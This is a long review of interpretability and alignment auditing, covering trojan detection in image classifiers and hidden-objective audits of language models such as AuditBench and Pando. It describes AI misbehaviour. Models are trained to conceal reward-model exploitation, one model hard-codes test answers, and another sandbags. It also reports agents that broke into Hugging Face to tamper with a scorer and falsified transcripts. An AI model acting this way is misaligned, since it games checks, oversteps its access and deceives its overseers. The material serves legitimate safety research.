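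Researchers tested nine synthesis methods on 1,000 people. For each trojan, participants saw ten images from a method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the best method's success rate as 49%. No method helped people find the style trojans. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best results overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

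The 2024 competition invited researchers to improve on this and to name the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans. Yun's team set a new record on the first task. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five teams that entered, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found only the spoon.

One of the teams with a perfect score used *TextCAVs* (2024), a method derived from TCAV. It replaces TCAV's example pictures with words, which a model trained on images and captions converts into directions in the network's activations. A user can therefore test thousands of words without collecting pictures. To find a trojan, the method searches for words that affect a class in the suspect network but not in a clean one. Yun's method also compares the suspect network with a clean one, and the EDS classifier made a similar comparison. An auditor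 would benefit from the same comparison if an earlier version of the model without the fault is available.

The competition is the best evidence in this group that interpretability tools can find a fault nobody has described. It was easier than an audit because entrants knew that the trojans existed and were looking for objects. Casper and colleagues also note that trojans usually create stronger associations than naturally arising faults do. Style trojans remained hard to find, so faults that affect the whole image, such as a change in its colours, may also be hard to find.

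### Does attribution tell more than looking at examples?

Casper and colleagues use the trojans to argue more broadly against attribution. A heatmap explains the output for an input that somebody already has. If no picture in the dataset contains a fork, no heatmap can reveal that forks produce "cicada". If one does, the user can see without a heatmap that the network called a fork a cicada. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution helped people less than examples did.

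The trigger does have to be in the data, which is a serious limit when searching for hidden objectives that affect a model only in rare situations. The claim that the heatmap then adds nothing is weaker, and holds best when the answer is visibly wrong. The horse classifier gave the right answer on photographs with the copyright tag, so its answers did not reveal the problem. As Delzer and Bender point out, test data often contain the same spurious features as the training data, so accuracy stays high too. In such cases a heatmap can show the user which of many ordinary details to investigate.

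A recent experiment on sound classifiers tests this more directly. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. In each faulty version of the data, one kind always came with a companion, such as applause with laughter. To find out what a network had learned, the method works as follows:

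1. Silence different parts of a recording and measure how the network's output changes.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have another language model look for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and keep those that at least three of the six models support.

Four of the five networks had learned the shortcut, since they did significantly worse on recordings without the companion sound. The method, which didn't need a list of suspected shortcuts, named laughter, male speech and speaking for three of them. For birds recorded with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate.

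But every recording of applause in the faulty data contained laughter, so a summary of the whole recordings might have mentioned laughter too. The fifth pair, dogs with clocks, is therefore the most informative. The network had not learned to use the clocks, and the method didn't mention them even though they were in the recordings. This suggests that attribution added something beyond a description of the data, but it is a single case, and the language models may be worse at recognising clocks. Running the same steps on unfiltered recordings would show how much attribution contributes.

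For text, *UNMASK* (2026) makes some progress without attribution. It tests a candidate feature on examples where the feature is present but the label it usually goes with is wrong. Suppose an actor's name appears in 200 negative film reviews and the model calls 60 of them positive (30%), but makes this mistake in only 10% of negative reviews without the name. The model is probably relying on the name. Only features that pass this test go on to a more demanding check with altered texts. This supports Casper's view that well-chosen examples can provide much of what is needed to find a defect, as long as the dataset contains enough exceptions.

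### Varying the strength of the fault

Most planted faults are unrealistically strong, and a method that finds a tag on every X-ray in a class may miss one that appears on only a tenth of them. Newer benchmarks let researchers measure this by varying how often the fault appears. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to the dog pictures in a training set, in 17 proportions from 0% to 100%. For each proportion, it checks whether the network labels ships with the patch as dogs, and whether the explanation locates the patch. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographs and links each class to a patch, a background or a colour tint in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. The tint is useful because it covers the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular place to mark.

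Planting a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, as the dogs and clocks showed, or that it uses nothing else. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, is designed to rule out other ways of reaching the right answer. If a question asks for an object in a certain position relative to another, the image also contains decoys that share the right object's colour or shape. A model that ignores the positions will tend to choose a decoy. When a model answers correctly, researchers can therefore be more confident that it used the positions and that a faithful explanation should show them.

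## Auditing a language model trained with a hidden objective

Researchers have planted faults in language models as well as image classifiers. The best-known case is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), for which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

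### A model that learned to please its grader

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. If the reward model has a flaw, such as giving extra points to answers that recommend bottled water, the language model can score higher by exploiting it.

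Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents that described many such flaws. They then trained it to exploit only some of them, which let them test what it had learned. If the model had learned only a set of habits, it would exploit only the flaws it had been trained to exploit. It also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the more general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when people tried to elicit it.

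### What the four teams used

The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the hidden objective.

Few of these tools came directly from explainable AI, and attribution scores for input words were not among the main techniques. Sparse autoencoders grew out of sparse coding. Training-data search is closest to XAI's data attribution, but it finds passages by their meaning and doesn't calculate whether they influenced the model. The prompting techniques come mostly from people's attempts to get chatbots to misbehave. One of them, user persona sampling, asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model has learned to hide its objective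 when it writes as the assistant, but it may be more likely to reveal it when it writes as someone else.

The game can't show whether the teams needed the internal tools. The winners had both the weights and the training data, so the results don't separate the effects of the two, and four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited, so a team that searched for the right words could find the objective almost written out. That would be unlikely for an objective that nobody had planted.

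### Replacing the teams with automated auditors

People who have learned the hidden objective can't repeat the audit, so Anthropic built language-model agents to do the auditing and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

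In one successful run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. However, the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so its success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review many suspicious transcripts.

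An auditor should also recognise when a model has nothing wrong with it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was an easier task than the 2025 game.

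### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench let researchers compare tools on more than one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator agent ordinary chat access to each of their 56 models, plus one other tool in 12 of the 13 set-ups. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and set-up. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

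Three of the tools (prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling) change how the agent gets text from the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with words the agent has chosen, and text completion gives it raw text to continue outside the chat format. The "scaffolded" versions use a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
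|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one behaviour, opposition to laws regulating AI. On one version of the model, the agent with only chat access found this in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with an autoencoder found it in 8. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. Two other ways of collecting the model's outputs, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, were more effective, and each succeeded in 15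 of 16 runs on the same model.

Despite these results, auditors may still sometimes need internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in practice, where a company would have to work out which guess was right. Since every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

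### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three likely reasons for it.

The agent often didn't use the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion, it never tried the tool. It also used prefilling badly, often forcing the model to begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. This helps explain why the helper model's ready-made prompts made such a difference.

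Other tools led the agent away from things it would have found by itself. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with only chat access, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries, because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. The summaries did help it find a tendency to defer to users, raising the number of successes from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

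The agent could fail to see what good evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Clinicians had similar difficulty interpreting the heatmaps that marked bones.

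### Where attribution was tested

None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups included a method that scores the parts of an input. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested such methods on 720 small language models. Each model had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no, which used between one and four of the input's ten labelled fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off, the level of oversight and the estimated risk.

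The researchers also controlled what the models said about themselves. A third of the models had learned to explain their true rule, a third had no training in explanation, and a third had learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that the rule didn't use. An auditing agent saw a model's answers to ten inputs, and sometimes the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs.

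Zhong and colleagues designed the test this way because a tool can seem useful when the auditor could have got the same information by asking. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add for an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples, the new input and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02 (in units based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points (√0.01 = 0.1). If the model's explanation already gives its rule truthfully and completely, I is 0 and no tool can help.

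The table shows how many answers the agent predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
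| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

The gradient here is close to the one behind the first saliency maps, but it scores each field instead of each pixel. Relevance patching (RelP) borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. These two methods, both derived from XAI, were the only internal tools that consistently helped. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to follow a computation through the network, did about as well as no tool or slightly worse. Asking the model directly worked best when it explained itself truthfully.

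An improvement of three to five points is small, but attribution helped more with identifying which fields mattered. The agent's score for naming the right fields was 61.6 out of 100 when it had no explanations and 78.4 with RelP. Its predictions improved less because it often failed to work out the exact thresholds, such as whether a risk of 70 or 80 triggered the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for the gradient, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. Those tools mostly responded to the input's topic. For example, an autoencoder may correctly detect that the text mentions logging without showing whether logging changes the answer, which is what an auditor needs to know.

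This is the best evidence so far that attribution can help an auditor when a model misleads people about its reasons. But the set-up suits attribution unusually well. The inputs resemble a loan application, with a short list of named fields, and every input triggers the rule. Someone auditing a chatbot usually has neither advantage. When the rules used four fields, the agent scored only about 61% even with the best tool, and guessing would give roughly 50%.

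### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief extra training on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. An objective that develops gradually throughout training might be more spread out and harder to read.

How easily an audit finds a hidden behaviour also depends on how researchers planted it. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, but helped much less with the others. A model trained on documents may reproduce something like them when it continues a raw text. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their model may have been easier to audit than one that had learned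 the same objective only from rewards.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that no one had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mainly from real conversations, and had another model pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

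The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. The last two are networks trained to describe activations in words. A language model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours.

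The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but these were normally visible in the conversation already. For the edits that did change the behaviour, a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions identified the feature as the cause only 0.6% of the time. Pando's autoencoders also described what was present but not what affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution, which is at least designed to measure such effects.

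Despite this result, the tools might still detect a real hidden objective. Most of the behaviours tested were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a plan to deceive someone might have a clearer representation inside the model. The test also excluded tools that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment itself. But Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, apply the result to Anthropic's own safety reports, which sometimes use activation readings to claim, for instance, that a model considered a forbidden action legitimate. They think such readings are only suggestive evidence about causes until someone runs an experiment, and that reports should separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have seen in the transcript.

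### How much depends on the auditor

An automated audit can give very different results when only the auditor's instructions change. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scenario, the target model responds and judge models score the result from 1 to 10. One behaviour they looked for was cheating on impossible programming tasks. They ran about 20 audits for each combination of two auditor models and two target models.

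Giving the auditor a real software project to imitate was meant to make the test more realistic. It lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one of the four combinations and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two already scored near the bottom of the scale. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score for all four, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

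In the second result, most of the effect remained when the researchers removed the records of the target's past behaviour and left only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The result is therefore weak evidence that auditors learn from those records. The abstract probably helped by explaining what kind of cheating to look for and how to provoke it. For two other behaviours, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect.

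A low score may therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor built a poor test. Slater and colleagues recommend careful trials before anyone relies on such a tool. Depending on a single paragraph of description is especially awkward when searching for hidden objectives, because nobody can describe an objective they don't yet suspect.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

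In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Because nobody had deliberately trained a hidden objective into the agents, the investigators had no known answer to check their conclusion against.

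According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, which was the obvious explanation. The investigation drew mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a shared board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

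*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the reasons agents gave in their private reasoning for joining the attack. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding the solution to a particular task and obtaining shared credentials.

The agents' actions support this reading. They had found a general way to produce correct answers within hours, days before the attack. If they had only wanted the answers, they could have stopped there. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, also told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers.

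This evidence has weaknesses. The agents' reasoning may have left out causes of their behaviour, as models' reasoning often omits hints that influenced their answers. Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. But the agents' messages, private reasoning and actions were consistent with one another, and the agents wrote much of this to one another rather than to a human reader. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

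The case gives some support to Marks and colleagues' choice of objective. Their model tried to please a reward model, and OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer, so the planted objective is less artificial than it may have seemed in 2025. But the agents discussed their aims openly in text. To find the motive, investigators needed access to that text and a way to search it, not a tool for reading activations. The same approach could fail with a model that kept its aim out of its reasoning, and it doesn't explain how training produced agents that cared so much about the score.

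### The four questions

The human teams and the AuditBench agent had to find a behaviour that nobody had described to them, a much harder task than most XAI studies set. Autoencoders, data search and scaffolded prompts all led to some successes in this setting. The evidence for attribution is weaker, because Pando's agents knew that there was a rule and that it used some of the ten fields.

Some auditing tools can reveal more than a heatmap about how a model behaves on inputs the auditor hasn't seen. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent with only chat access rarely discovered this, and none of the internal tools helped. With scaffolded persona sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented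 users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which supplied the trigger for its own hidden behaviour. The methods that build an image classifier's trigger from the network do something similar.

**Resisting concealment.** Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models with a stronger method that explicitly penalised confessions. On these models, the agent was on average slightly less successful with the internal tools than with chat alone. Among the strongly trained models that had learned from example conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Attribution held up better in Pando, where RelP was almost as accurate for models that gave false explanations as for models that gave true ones. But Zhong and colleagues had trained those models only to give false explanations in words, not to produce misleading gradients, which an owner or a more capable model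 might have reason to do.

**Checking against a known truth.** Auditors can check a tool's findings against the objective planted in a model, and using several planting methods showed how much a tool's success can depend on the method. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments offer another reliable check, which works even if nobody planted the behaviour: edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour changes. Auditors could have tested the motive of OpenAI's agents this way, for example by truthfully telling new agents that the scorer would not read their transcripts. If the agents then stopped trying to learn about the scorer once they had an answer, that would be stronger evidence of their motive than the reasons they wrote down.

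## Attribution methods reused inside language models

The first saliency maps used gradients to score pixels. Researchers now use the same calculation to score the internal parts of a language model and find which ones produced an answer. They can check the scores directly by changing a part and measuring the effect on the output.

### Activation patching: swapping one internal value

Most language models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

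Activation patching tests whether one of these parts matters. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
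2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one value, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the model's score for "Mary" rises relative to its score for "John".

If a single swap changes the answer to "Mary", the swapped part of the model probably carries information about who gave the bag. Because the prompts differ in only one word, the comparison leaves out everything the model does the same way for both, including how it predicts that a name should come next.

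The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the right answer. Putting one head's clean value into the corrupted run restores the answer, so the head looks important. Putting its corrupted value into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still works.

Each swap requires another run of the model. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Larger models have far more parts to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions in a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt.

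### Estimating every swap at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If m is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" and a is an internal value, the estimated effect of the swap is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

with the gradient taken on the corrupted prompt. One backward pass gives the gradient for every internal value, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough for all the estimates. For the GPT-2 XL example, Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

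The formula is a first-order approximation, which means it assumes that m changes along a straight line. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 2):

| Value in the run | Value swapped in | True change in m | Gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −4 × 1 = −4 |

The estimate is right in the first row, misses the effect completely in the second and exaggerates it in the third. A miss is usually worse than an exaggeration because researchers often use the estimates to choose which parts to test with real swaps. They will find out when they test a part that its effect was exaggerated, but they may never test a part with an estimate of zero.

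Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common causes of misses. The first is the problem in the second row, which often occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. They corrected it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

The second problem is cancellation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1, but overstating the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimate of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation with a different layer blocked each time, then average the sizes of the estimates. In two of the worst errors this corrected, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect.

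Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of most individual heads and layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Swapping the whole residual stream is a large change, and a linear approximation is usually good only for small ones.

### Finding circuits with imperfect estimates

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a model that together perform a task. To find circuits, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection in a model by attribution patching and kept the highest-scoring ones. They compared the results with circuits that people had already worked out for three tasks. Their method did better than a much slower one based on activation patching on two of the tasks, and worse on the third.

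This was surprising because the estimates themselves were poor. In a small model that completes descriptions of computer code, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as they should have been. The method also fails completely if the chosen measure is at its minimum before any swap, because every gradient is then zero.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the human-made circuits are imperfect, and that nobody can make this comparison for a task people don't yet understand. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would face such a task.

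Integrated Gradients corrects the errors in the ReLU example. As *a* goes from 1 to 5, the gradient is 0 for a quarter of the way and 1 for the rest, so its average is 3/4 and the estimate is 4 × 3/4 = 3. The opposite swap gives −3, which is also correct. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of Syed and colleagues' method to which Hanna and colleagues added this correction in 2024.

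### Relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse classifier's heatmaps, can also score the internal parts of a model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for attention heads by stopping the backward calculation before it reached the input.

According to *XAI for Transformers* (2022), the original rules gave unreliable explanations of transformers, mainly because of attention heads and normalisation, a step that rescales activations by how much they vary. The paper's solution is to treat the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants during the backward calculation, which makes both operations linear.

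Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to pass through the attention weights as well. A softmax function produces these weights by turning a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Their rule gives score xᵢ the relevance

Rᵢ = xᵢ(rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ)

where sᵢ is the weight that the softmax produces from xᵢ and rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has 0, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. A constant term absorbs the remaining 0.76.

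Achtibat and colleagues report that their explanations were more faithful than those from other methods on several language and vision models. They also changed the models' internal values to see what individual neurons did. A model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and the method identified a neuron that responded to words like "freezing" and "winter". When the researchers disabled this neuron and activated one for dry climates, the answer became "Desert". When they activated a neuron for sweets instead, it became "Candy Store". These results are good evidence about those neurons, but they come from a single illustrative prompt.

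Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) combined LRP with attribution patching in *RelP*. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. They tested it in eight models on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, and compared the estimates with the results of real swaps. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. This case was especially favourable to RelP, and the improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

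They also looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects, for example choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit's score − empty model's score) / (full model's score − empty model's score)

where the empty model has all its parts set to their average values. If the full model scores 4, the empty model 0 and the circuit alone 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. In a small model, about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, although RelP needs only one backward pass.

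But the features didn't account for the whole computation. When Jafari and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct, performance collapsed. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) adds that accurate estimates of individual parts' effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because researchers estimate each effect separately and the parts may interact.

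### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that draws an attribution graph of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute made of sparse features, similar to those of an autoencoder. It also holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at their values for that prompt, the same simplification as in "XAI for Transformers". Each feature's effect on a later one is then its activation times a fixed weight. These effects are exact for the substitute, but the original model may work differently.

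Anthropic's researchers tested their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are mostly successes.

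### Word highlights that helped people find failures

Safety researchers have also used attribution in its older form, to highlight words for a person. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to recognise story passages in which someone gets injured, and paid people to find injury passages that the classifier missed. To help them, a tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

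| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After further training on such failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool reduced the time by 35% to 41%. Because it combined highlights with suggested replacements, the study doesn't show how much the highlights contributed. The searchers also knew what kind of failure they were looking for. Still, Ziegler and colleagues measured whether people found more faults in the same time, which would also be a sensible test for an auditing tool.

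### Who developed the methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how two communities came to study the internals of language models. Since about 2016, NLP researchers had been studying what individual neurons, attention heads and layers do. The other community began by studying image networks. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which were drawing growing criticism at the time, partly because of the randomisation tests.

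When the mechanistic interpretability community turned to language models in 2021, many of its members came from outside NLP and were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods, and one wrote that a paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the community's popular tutorials often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, and that gradient attribution, which the term "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude, has since become one of the community's own tools.

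The origins of the main steps are mixed:

| Step | Who took it | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula for internal parts | Image-network researchers, 2016–2017 | Making networks cheaper to run |
| Activation patching in language models | NLP researchers, including Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Locating gender bias |
| Attribution patching | Nanda, in a project begun at Anthropic | Finding circuits in large models |
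| Scoring connections | Syed and colleagues, from a prototype built at a hackathon | Explaining large models, partly because of alignment risks |
| LRP for modern language models | Achtibat and colleagues, an XAI group in Berlin | Understanding bias and false statements |
| RelP | Jafari and colleagues, an XAI group in Berlin, with Nanda | Interpreting, trusting and controlling models |

Kramár and colleagues credit the formula to Nanda and to the 2016 and 2017 papers, so it didn't originate with either XAI or safety research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a popular guide by Nanda attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. However, Nanda's post on attribution patching names Vig and colleagues' work as the earliest example of activation patching he knew of.

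### Would safety researchers have built these tools anyway?

One view is that academic XAI saved safety researchers from developing these tools themselves. The best evidence is RelP, which reuses propagation rules that XAI researchers spent years working out and was the most helpful internal tool in the Pando tests. Nanda also calls Integrated Gradients his favourite attribution method and says it is easy to extend from a model's inputs to its internal parts.

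The opposing view is that the useful steps came from people with safety aims who did not follow XAI's standards. They wanted to know what a model computes rather than what would satisfy a user, and they treated attribution as a source of guesses to check. Nanda, for example, presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. Checking attributions with such tests is a better standard than asking whether a heatmap looks reasonable.

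XAI and NLP researchers had used interventions before safety researchers made them more routine. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from horse pictures, and Bau and colleagues switched off units in a scene classifier.

Stephen Casper, who led the trojan study of image classifiers, criticised both communities in a series of forum posts in 2023. He argued that interpretability researchers rarely showed that their tools were useful for practical tasks, and that those in AI safety were also too isolated and kept reinventing or renaming existing ideas. The later work on RelP partly addresses the isolation, since it brought an XAI group together with a leading safety researcher.

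Citations are weak evidence in the dispute. They show which earlier papers researchers knew about and chose to mention, and the history of activation patching shows that citations can credit the wrong paper. Even a complete record of who influenced whom wouldn't show what would have happened without XAI.

Some tools would probably have appeared without explainability research. The formula for attribution patching is a standard approximation from calculus, and image researchers were already using it for purposes other than explanation. Nanda also suggested treating normalisation divisors as constants, one of the two main changes in "XAI for Transformers". But he only proposed this as a possible fix, while the Berlin researchers developed a full set of rules and tested them. Without their work, safety researchers might have needed months or years to get equally good estimates, and citation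 counts can't show how long it would have taken.

Credit for RelP is especially hard to divide between the communities. German public funding supported the Berlin institute, and the foundational experiments took place during MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. MATS might have had nobody who knew LRP well enough to apply it to patching without the institute, and the institute's researchers might not have tried this outside MATS. Each could then claim that the result depended on it, so adding their claims together would count some of the credit twice.
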